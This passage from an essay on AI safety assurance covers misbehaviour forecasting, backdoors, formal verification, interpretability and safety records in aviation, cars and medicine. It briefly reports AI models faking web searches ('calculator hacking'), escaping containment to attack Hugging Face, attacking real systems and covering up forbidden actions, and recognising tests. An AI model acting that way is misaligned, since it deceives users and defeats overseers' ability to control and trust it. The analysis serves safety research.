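Williams and colleagues made the most realistic attempt to forecast misbehaviour before release. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared these forecasts with the model's actual behaviour. Over several releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's,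 but they were more accurate where rates had changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering might remove. Rarer dangers would require more data. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

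### What would settle the question

Blind trials would show how far to trust these forecasts. One team could plant faults of known rarity in a large model, including some that only unusual requests trigger. A second team could then estimate the overall risk without knowing what the faults were. If the estimates were accurate for failures as rare as one in ten million, across several generations of models and in agents that use tools, regulators could rely on testing for far more systems than they can now. A clean test record would justify much less confidence in general-purpose agents if forecasters kept missing the faults that depend on unusual requests.

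Developers could also run all their safeguards on the same attacks and publish how often they fail together. At present, anyone who multiplies the failure rates of separate layers has to assume that the layers fail independently. Such a study would quickly reveal strong overlaps, as in the clinic, but it could still miss very rare joint failures.

Neither experiment would cover dangerous inputs that nobody has thought to include. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there are too many possible inputs for a search to give confidence that an AI will never behave catastrophically. It proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it. If that worked on frontier models, it would come close to the breakthrough that campaigners want, and engineers could use the estimate in an ordinary safety case.

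## Whether safety can be proved or fully explained

Testing covers only the inputs that testers try, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without checking every pair. A proof could rule out failures that would take centuries of testing to find, and a complete explanation of how a neural network works might do the same. Researchers have pursued both goals for years, but in 2026 a leading programme in each field turned to more modest ones.

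### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for proof. Bengio and Russell, who co-wrote it, later signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The paper defines an AI system as "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that other people can audit.

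The strongest form of the guarantee is a formal proof that the system will meet the specification on every input. A weaker form is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the weakest is an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. All three depend on the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and to err on the side of caution where engineers are unsure. They also want the specification to reflect how much risk society will accept, ideally after public deliberation.

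They rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |
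| Verifier | None | Software that keeps generating new inputs to try to fool the AI | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Ordinary testing is near the bottom of the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it can find failures and support rough estimates, but they give several reasons why it cannot provide a strong guarantee. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got past its safeguards within a day of its release. A saboteur could give a model a backdoor, which makes it behave badly in response to a hidden trigger and is extremely hard to detect without knowing that trigger. Models may also recognise tests, and their inputs may drift over time, partly because powerful AI will itself change the world. Dalrymple and colleagues expect these problems to matter most for systems that can act with some autonomy or that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic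 misuse.

The plan does not require anyone to understand the AI. The verifier can check the system's outputs instead of its internals.

### A water tank

Suppose a neural network controls the inlet of a water tank. The tank overflows above 1,000 litres, and the pump burns out if the level falls below 100. The safety specification is therefore that the level must stay between 100 and 1,000 litres. The world model is one equation, applied once a minute:

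*next level = current level + inflow − demand*

The inflow is between 0 and 50 litres a minute, and customers' demand is between 0 and 30.

Engineers could try to verify the network, but it is much easier to put a few lines of ordinary code between the network and the valve. The code leaves the network in charge except in two situations:

- If the level is above 950 litres, it closes the inlet.
- If the level is below 130 litres, it lets in at least 30 litres a minute.

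To prove that this works, suppose the level is acceptable now. If the level is at most 950 litres, it can rise by at most 50, so it will not pass 1,000. If it is above 950, the inlet is closed and the level cannot rise. If the level is at least 130, it can fall by at most 30, which leaves at least 100. If it is below 130, at least 30 litres come in and at most 30 go out, so the level cannot fall. The level will therefore be acceptable a minute from now, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute. The proof holds for any neural network, even one trained to make the tank overflow.

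It also depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could be false | What engineers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Demand never exceeds 30 litres a minute | Firefighters connect a hose | Fit a flow limiter to the outlet |
| The sensor is accurate | It is off by up to 10 litres | Change the thresholds to 940 and 140 litres |
| The valve obeys the code | It sticks open | Add a second valve |
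| The level is acceptable at the start | Staff switch on the system with the tank empty | Check the level first |
| The specification covers everything that matters | The water goes stale | Add a rule about water quality |

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for doubt about the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, the probability that the system stays safe for *n* steps is at least

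*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

A year has 525,600 minutes. If *ε* is one in a million, the proof supports only a 59% chance of a safe year. For a 99% chance, *ε* would have to be about one in 52 million. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 300 years of records from one tank with no surprises to show that directly.

The statistical problem therefore remains, but it now concerns valves, sensors and customers instead of the neural network. This is an improvement, because engineers understand valves much better than neural networks and can use records from thousands of other valves.

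### Harm, people and hardware

The tank is an easy case because its specification is a pair of numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a comparable specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next. A rule against advice the AI *believes* is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Engineers could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but a system that optimises it may find ways to score well and still do harm.

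*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, also points out that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because no formula defines those properties.

Sometimes it is easier to specify what the whole system should do. Engineers can state precisely that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can write a formula for which pixels show one. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest narrow guarantees that need no general definition of harm, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area.

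People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose allowing for a whole range of human behaviour instead of predicting it, much as the tank model allows any demand up to 30 litres. This works for a tank, but a model of a chatbot's users would have to allow for almost anything they might do, and then hardly any advice would be provably safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI could endanger humanity only if it could make complicated plans that reliably worked. If so, accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument isn't very convincing. The AI's model might be as opaque as the AI itself, and they accept that accuracy and intelligibility may conflict. A verifier also has to consider every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. Their better answer is that every approach to safety relies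 on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires people to write them down.

Verifying the network itself becomes harder as the network grows. In one common design, each unit either passes on a signal or outputs zero. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification software can skip most of these patterns, but not always enough of them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as the networks grow. Verifying a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind language models, also requires exponentially growing amounts of memory in the worst case.

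Even a correct proof about software does not cover parts of the machine that the proof's model leaves out. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. One precaution is to monitor the proof's assumptions during operation and switch to a simpler backup system when an assumption fails. For example, a meter on the tank's outlet could detect the firefighters' hose. This helps only if there is still time to act after the assumption fails.

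### What the impossibility results rule out

Several papers published in 2026 prove that verification has limits. It is easy to read more into them than they establish.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides which ones may run. The programs must never "open the safe". The gatekeeper wants a rulebook that approves every safe program and no unsafe one, with evidence for each approval that a computer can check. Pérez-Acle proves that no such rulebook exists.

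One program in the paper checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote, is that no such number exists. To approve the program, the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture. AI may well settle the conjecture soon, but the theorem implies that there will always be other programs the gatekeeper cannot verify.

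Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because anyone who runs one for long enough will see it open the safe. For two other rules, "never reveal a secret" and "always answer eventually", no rulebook can cover all the violations either. A time limit makes every case decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program in a sealed environment until time runs out. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program this way in every case.

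The gatekeeper can still approve many useful programs and refuse the rest. Some operating systems already do this with the eBPF verifier, which admits an extension to the system's core only if it can prove the extension safe. This approach rejects some safe programs, but many of those do nothing useful. Pérez-Acle shows how to build such a program for any rulebook. The program opens the safe if the rulebook approves it and otherwise does nothing. A sound rulebook never approves the program, so it never does anything.

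Other refusals would be a greater loss. In experiments with tiny machines, Pérez-Acle tried a very crude rule, which approves only machines that contain no instruction to open the safe. It approved 72% of the safe machines with three states but only 47% of those with five. A better rule would approve more of them, but the theorem does not determine how many more.

Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one that Pérez-Acle could identify. But programs designed to fool a particular checker defeated every time-saving checker. A capable AI trying to get past a checker would write programs of that kind.

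*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* describes a similar limit that applies even to systems that never change, so freezing an AI after training would not avoid it. The paper also distinguishes questions that no algorithm can answer in every case from those that an algorithm can answer only with a possibly impractical amount of computing. A regulator could handle both by accepting a method that is sometimes inconclusive and refusing approval when it is.

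Hasan (2026) claims a broader limit in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that any formal proof system has a level of complexity above which it can never prove both that a record complies with a policy and that the record is that complex. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every highly complex record that complies.

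That conclusion does not follow. Consider a log of a million random inlet settings for the water tank, each between 0 and 50 litres. Its complexity is almost certainly very high, because no short program would produce it. But anyone can read the log and prove that every setting is within the permitted range. The theorem prevents people from proving how complex the log is, and a regulator has no reason to ask about that.

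Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. None of the theorems establishes whether a developer could design one useful, very capable system along with a proof of its safety.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, set out to put these ideas into practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI and use it to develop products with mathematical safety guarantees for fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. It hoped that working examples would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

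The machine-learning strand was central to that plan. ARIA intended to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on detailed proposals, then cancelled the strand.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved the £18 million it had meant for fine-tuning models into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Presumably, models that companies had already built could now do much of the work. Second, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann, who directs the programme and co-wrote the 2024 paper, now wants to make society more resilient instead.

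The programme is starting with cybersecurity. Teams use AI to build security-critical software with proofs that a computer can check. They work in eight-week sprints, and a red team attacks each finished system. An earlier DARPA programme is a good precedent. Its verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter.

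Ammann still hopes to extend safety proofs to power grids, medical devices and other systems that contain neural networks. One approach is to have AI search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. In the tank example, the range from 100 to 1,000 litres plays a similar role. Choosing the range and the thresholds takes some thought, but checking that the level cannot leave the range takes only a few lines.

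ARIA cancelled the strand without having built the general-purpose gatekeeper, so the cancellation is not evidence that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. The decision had more to do with politics and timing. People who strongly supported gatekeepers, and had money to build one, no longer expected governments to agree on them soon enough. As a result, a programme that might have tested the idea on powerful AI is due to end in 2027 without having done so.

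Alignment still matters even with the proofs. Ammann says that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### Proofs get cheaper

Dalrymple and colleagues predicted that AI would take over much of the work of writing proofs, and this has begun to happen. Verifying real software used to take experts years. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. Claude worked on the compiled code, which is the version computers run, and found bugs that people had missed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026), the proofs came to 180 million lines,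 or about 1.5 million per library.

Nobody will read a proof that long, but a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof of any length. People then need to trust only the checker and the statement that the AI has proved.

The hard part is now stating what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), two employees of a verification company discuss an Anthropic engineer who used Claude to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but point out that it doesn't show the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model and specification that somebody wrote down. Their company sells help with specifications, so they have an interest in saying this, but Ammann says much the same. An AI could prove the tank theorem in seconds, but the proof wouldn't show whether the real tank overflows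 at 1,000 litres or at 900.

These proofs, too, are about ordinary software, and they don't make the neural network any easier to understand. They may contribute to AI safety mainly by strengthening the software around the network. For example, a proof could have ruled out the flaw through which OpenAI's agents escaped before they attacked Hugging Face, if someone had thought to specify the property that the flaw violated.

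In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Formal verification of security properties, intended to prevent specific acts such as the unauthorised removal of data, came ninth. Better sharing of incident information came second and permission systems for AI agents third. That order seems reasonable for the next few years, because companies can adopt information sharing and permission systems without waiting for a specification of safe behaviour.

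### Explaining the network

If researchers fully understood a network, engineers could include its internal workings in a safety case instead of treating it as a black box. They might find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, or see that a model was behaving well only because it had recognised that it was being tested.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks down into understandable components and describe how those components interact to produce behaviour. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made better progress. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools,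 though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

The change is largely due to urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written part may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A team could make this change even if it still thought a full explanation was possible, since a discovery in ten years would not help with models that are misbehaving now.

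Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind's team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, a change it announced in the December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Because two of the leading teams have left the same long-term project within about a year, regulators should not count on it to succeed soon.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more hopeful, arguing that individual neurons are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), summarises the evidence. In the networks Goodfire studied, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons also had a single identifiable function, and automated descriptions of when a neuron would fire were good enough to predict its behaviour. The writer notes that outsiders cannot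 tell whether this holds for leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

The result is encouraging, but safety is harder to establish than low average prediction error. If a model misbehaves once in ten million conversations, a simplified version of it could omit the cause and still predict ordinary text almost perfectly.

### What would settle whether a breakthrough is attainable

ARIA's original plan would still make a good experiment. A team could build a gatekeeper for part of an energy network and publish its world model, specification and guarantee in advance. Independent engineers would then record every violation and every time the network did something the model did not allow for. If violations stayed within the guaranteed rate for several years, and the same held in other fields that involve a lot of human behaviour, the method would be worth extending. If most failures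 came from assumptions that nobody had written down, better provers would not help much.

Researchers could test interpretability by examining a frontier model's internals and predicting how it would respond to unusual inputs before anyone ran it. Another team should plant backdoors in some of the models. Accurate predictions across several generations of models would suggest that a full explanation, or one complete enough for a safety case, was within reach.

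Researchers need a separate test of whether harm can be formally specified. Several teams could each turn a plain rule, such as "do not give dangerous medical advice", into a formal specification. A capable AI would then search for answers that met the specification but that doctors judged dangerous. If it kept finding them, a proof that a chatbot met the specification would offer patients little protection, however rigorous the proof was. This experiment would cost less than the others, and researchers could run it now. It would also address the part of the problem that making proofs easier to produce has done least to solve.

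## What the record shows in aircraft, cars and medicine

Engineers made boilers, bridges and aircraft much safer without proving that any of them was safe. Defenders of incremental assurance can cite this as a model for AI, while people who want a breakthrough can reply that the engineers could rely on physics. Both sides are partly right about the older technologies, and more recent evidence from cars and medicine shows when incremental assurance works for AI.

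### Boilers and bridges

Steam boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, even though engineers had the basic theory early on. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is

*stress = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness*

At a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the walls of a boiler with a 30-inch radius and plates three-eighths of an inch thick are under a stress of 8,000 pounds per square inch. Good wrought iron could bear more than five times that. But an owner could not learn from the stress formula that rust had thinned the plates, that the water was low or that someone had tied down the safety valve.

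Research and regulation made steam boilers safer, but the process took about 80 years. In the 1830s the US government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why steamboat boilers exploded. Its researchers burst boilers on purpose and discredited some popular explanations. Congress did not pass a strong inspection law until 1852, and in 1865 an explosion on the steamboat Sultana still killed more than 1,000 people. American engineers published a national boiler code in 1915, ten years after an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58.

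Bridges have a similar history. By one often-repeated estimate, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s fell within a decade. That figure is rough, since nobody kept a national register, but collapses were certainly common. Ignorance of theory does not fully explain them. In 1847 the American engineer Squire Whipple published a correct way to calculate the forces in a truss, but many builders did not use it, and those who did could still get the loads wrong or buy bad iron.

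Scotland's Tay Bridge fell in a storm in 1879, killing about 75 people. Its designer had made no special allowance for wind. British officials then required railway bridges to withstand a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot. Nobody had a good theory of how wind acts on large structures, so the rule included a large safety margin. This made bridges more expensive, but officials did not have to wait for better science before adopting the rule.

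Preventing the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State would have required better science. The bridge met the wind standards of its day, but a moderate wind twisted it apart in 1940, four months after it opened. Those standards treated wind as a steady push, and the bridge was lighter and more flexible than earlier bridges of its length. After the collapse, engineers had to study how wind can make a flexible deck oscillate, and they began testing models of long bridges in wind tunnels.

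Engineers used theory to work out how strong a structure had to be. Codes and inspections made builders apply that theory and filled some of its gaps, and accidents revealed hazards that neither the theory nor the codes had covered. New theory mattered most when a design went beyond past experience, which gives some support to people who doubt that old methods will work on advanced AI.

Like the boiler code, modern safety standards for software list the precautions engineers should take at each level of risk. Adler and Klaes (2022) argue in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that such lists transfer poorly to machine learning. The standards do not specify how effective each precaution has to be, so nobody can check whether a new precaution for AI is as good as an old one for ordinary code. Adler and Klaes would let makers choose their own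 precautions and defend them in an assurance case.

### Aircraft

Airlines have one of the best safety records of any industry, and aircraft software engineers rely mostly on code reviews, automated analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, state that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that the aircraft's systems met their safety requirements. They attribute the failures that did occur to the requirements themselves, which left out a hazard or dealt with it badly.

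The Boeing 737 MAX is their main example. Boeing certified it as a new version of a jet that regulators had first approved in 1967, so the company had to justify only the changes. One change was MCAS, software that could push the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail surface that controls the nose about four times as far, and some officials assessing the aircraft did not learn of this. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within seconds.

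In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It sent pilots a warning but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Regulators grounded the fleet only after a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

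Step-by-step certification of the 737 MAX failed in two ways. Evidence from older 737s did not apply to an aircraft with the MCAS flight-control software, and nobody adequately reassessed the whole aircraft as changes accumulated. An international panel of regulators later advised the FAA to make such reassessments. The FAA also underestimated how urgent its findings from the first crash were. A formal proof that the software met its specification would not have helped, because MCAS did what its specification required.

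The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, takes an incremental approach, in which companies and officials gain experience on individual projects and revise their methods as they go. It starts with small drones, experimental aircraft and functions whose failure would have only minor effects, then moves on to passenger flights and more critical functions.

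The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in flight. Developers can put learned AI through safety assurance again whenever they update it. They cannot do this with learning AI because there is no fixed version to examine. The FAA expected learning AI to remain a research topic for more than three years.

Even learned AI is hard to certify, because engineers cannot trace the numbers in a neural network back to the aircraft's requirements. The FAA also concedes that a network's odd behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable".

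One FAA research project concerns guards like the ones Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The FAA asks why a backup system that can guarantee safe performance is only the backup. A reasonable answer is that the backup may be able to do something simple, such as level the wings, but not the whole job. Someone still has to show that levelling the wings is safe wherever the backup might take over.

The FAA hoped that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned AI between 2027 and 2029. They still have a lot to do. The abstract of *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, although the research behind it ended in 2024. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) applies a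 newer method to an AI that lines up an aircraft with the runway. The method requires engineers to argue that they intended the right behaviour, that the system produces it, and that nothing else the system does is dangerous. The FAA considers the last of these the largest challenge for AI.

European regulators are at a similar stage. They proposed their first AI rules for aviation in November 2025 and had not responded to public comments by September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The proposed rules cover AI that assists people or works alongside them, and a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation.

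Aviation regulators combine the two policies. They allow AI gradually where failure would have minor effects, and they expect developers to wait where failure would be catastrophic and no accepted method of assurance exists yet. Airlines lose fairly little by waiting because conventional software already flies their aircraft well. Waiting would do more harm in an industry where the existing alternative kills many people.

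### Driverless cars

Driving is such an industry, since human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the US. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports federal regulators require. It compares them with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

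| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The crash numbers are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random events, and they account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. One possible error is in Waymo's adjustment for injury crashes, which raises the human rate because people do not report about 32% of these crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be large, at about 74%. The top row is less reliable because its total is only three and Waymo leaves out any crash for which it cannot get the police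 report, so a few missing crashes would matter.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but independent researchers have found similar ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the data covered few miles, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

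Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is the right benchmark for deciding whether Waymo makes the roads safer today, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's figures also leave out freeways, where it has driven too little to compare, and cover no city that gets much snow.

It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show this, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

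Its total also combines many versions of the software, because no single version would have enough miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers only 56.7 million miles across 11 types of crash. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether each new version is ready, and later checks that process against the crash data. A regulator can therefore use the record to judge how well Waymo approves its software, but a good record does not guarantee that the next update is safe.

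Waymo's recalls show how it corrects its mistakes. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted how it would move. Every car in a fleet has the same software, so they can all repeat an error, whereas other drivers don't automatically repeat one person's mistake. One correction can also fix every car, and Waymo updated the fleet within weeks.

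Corrections don't always work the first time. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars were still passing stopped school buses after the company had tried to fix the problem. Waymo then recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. The buses carried cameras, so the failure could be discovered without an injury.

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, fared much worse. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, a manoeuvre meant to make such situations safer. The car dragged her about 20 feet. The safeguard caused some of the harm because the engineers had not allowed for a person under the car.

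Cruise might have recovered from the accident, but its first written report to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later, and the company eventually admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Regulators can learn from an accident only if they find out what happened, and in this case they at first depended on a company with a reason to hide it.

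The gap in the data extends beyond one company. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars but could not calculate a crash rate, because federal rules don't require companies to report their mileage, though Waymo does so voluntarily. Others do not. David Harkey, the institute's president, says the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

### Medicine

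The best evidence for an AI system in medicine comes from a Swedish breast screening trial. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, two read those with the highest scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

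Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that it cut the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%. The researchers followed the women for two years and counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which screening had missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, though that difference could have been due to chance.

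The trial worked without anyone having to explain how the network recognised a tumour, because the task was narrow, the women resembled those who would come for screening the following year, and later diagnoses revealed many of the mistakes. Random assignment also provided a fair benchmark, which is harder to find for cars. But the result applies to AI and radiologists working together in a Swedish screening programme. A hospital that used the same software with less experienced radiologists, or let it discard low-risk mammograms unread, would need new evidence.

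It would also need to consider what happens when the software changes. Under US law, the maker of an AI device can now agree on changes with the FDA in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes each change, how the maker will test the new version and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain its breast cancer software on images from a new type of scanner, and to release the new version only if it found at least as many cancers as the old one in a fresh set of images. The company could not use that plan to extend the software to lungs.

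This is a good compromise for small, foreseeable changes. It lets developers correct faults quickly and keeps each new version close enough to the last for most of the old evidence to apply. Its weakness is that the developer runs the tests, so the FDA has to get the tests right before it knows how the new version will behave.

Most AI devices reach the market with much less evidence than the Swedish trial produced. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, examined 950 FDA-authorised devices. Sixty of them had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices that had not been validated on patients. A modest clinical study would probably have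 revealed many of these faults.

Only about 6% of the devices had recalls, but this is limited reassurance because a company can't recall a device until somebody notices a fault. Faults can stay hidden for a long time, as they did in a sepsis alarm from Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems. Hundreds of US hospitals used the alarm, which did not go through FDA review. In 2021 Wong and colleagues checked it against the records of one hospital system in Michigan and found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Doctors had not spotted this in everyday use because many patients develop sepsis anyway and a missed alert, unlike a plane crash, leaves no trace.

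### When people can learn from failure

Incremental assurance has worked best where most of these conditions held:

1. The system has a bounded use, so engineers can list most of the hazards and run tests that resemble the real task.
2. People outside the company can see the failures.
3. Each failure does limited harm.
4. There is time to correct a fault before it does much more damage.
5. The design is stable enough for old evidence to apply to new versions.

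An industry can partly make up for a weak condition with a strong one. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people, but investigators recover the flight recorders and regulators can ground every aircraft of that type. The 737 MAX had a second fatal crash because the FAA waited to ground it after the first.

The third and fourth conditions also depend on how widely people use a system. The harm that a fault does before anyone fixes it is roughly

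*failures per use × uses per day × days until the fix × harm per failure*

Suppose an update causes the prescription clinic's software to send out one wrong renewal in 1,000, and staff take 30 days to notice. At 500 renewals a day, 15 patients get the wrong prescription. If 10,000 clinics install the update on the same day, 150,000 patients do. The error rate is the same, but the developer has lost the chance to learn from a small failure. It could have sent the update to ten clinics first, which would have produced about five errors a day in total, enough for someone to notice quite soon. However, a staged release would not help if a single failure could be catastrophic, because the first error could cause the catastrophe.

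Regulators can change these conditions. They can restrict a driverless car to certain streets, require companies to report crashes and mileage, or make them release updates to a few users first. Boiler inspectors similarly made owners test their boilers with pressurized cold water, so that a weak boiler would split and leak rather than explode, as it would have if full of steam.

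## What assurance of general-purpose models has caught and missed

Developers of frontier models rely heavily on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In 2026 evaluations revealed some dangerous behaviours before release and missed others. In several cases the models attacked real organisations during the evaluations. These events help show whether the conditions that let people learn from failures in aircraft and cars also hold for general-purpose AI.

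### What an evaluation can establish

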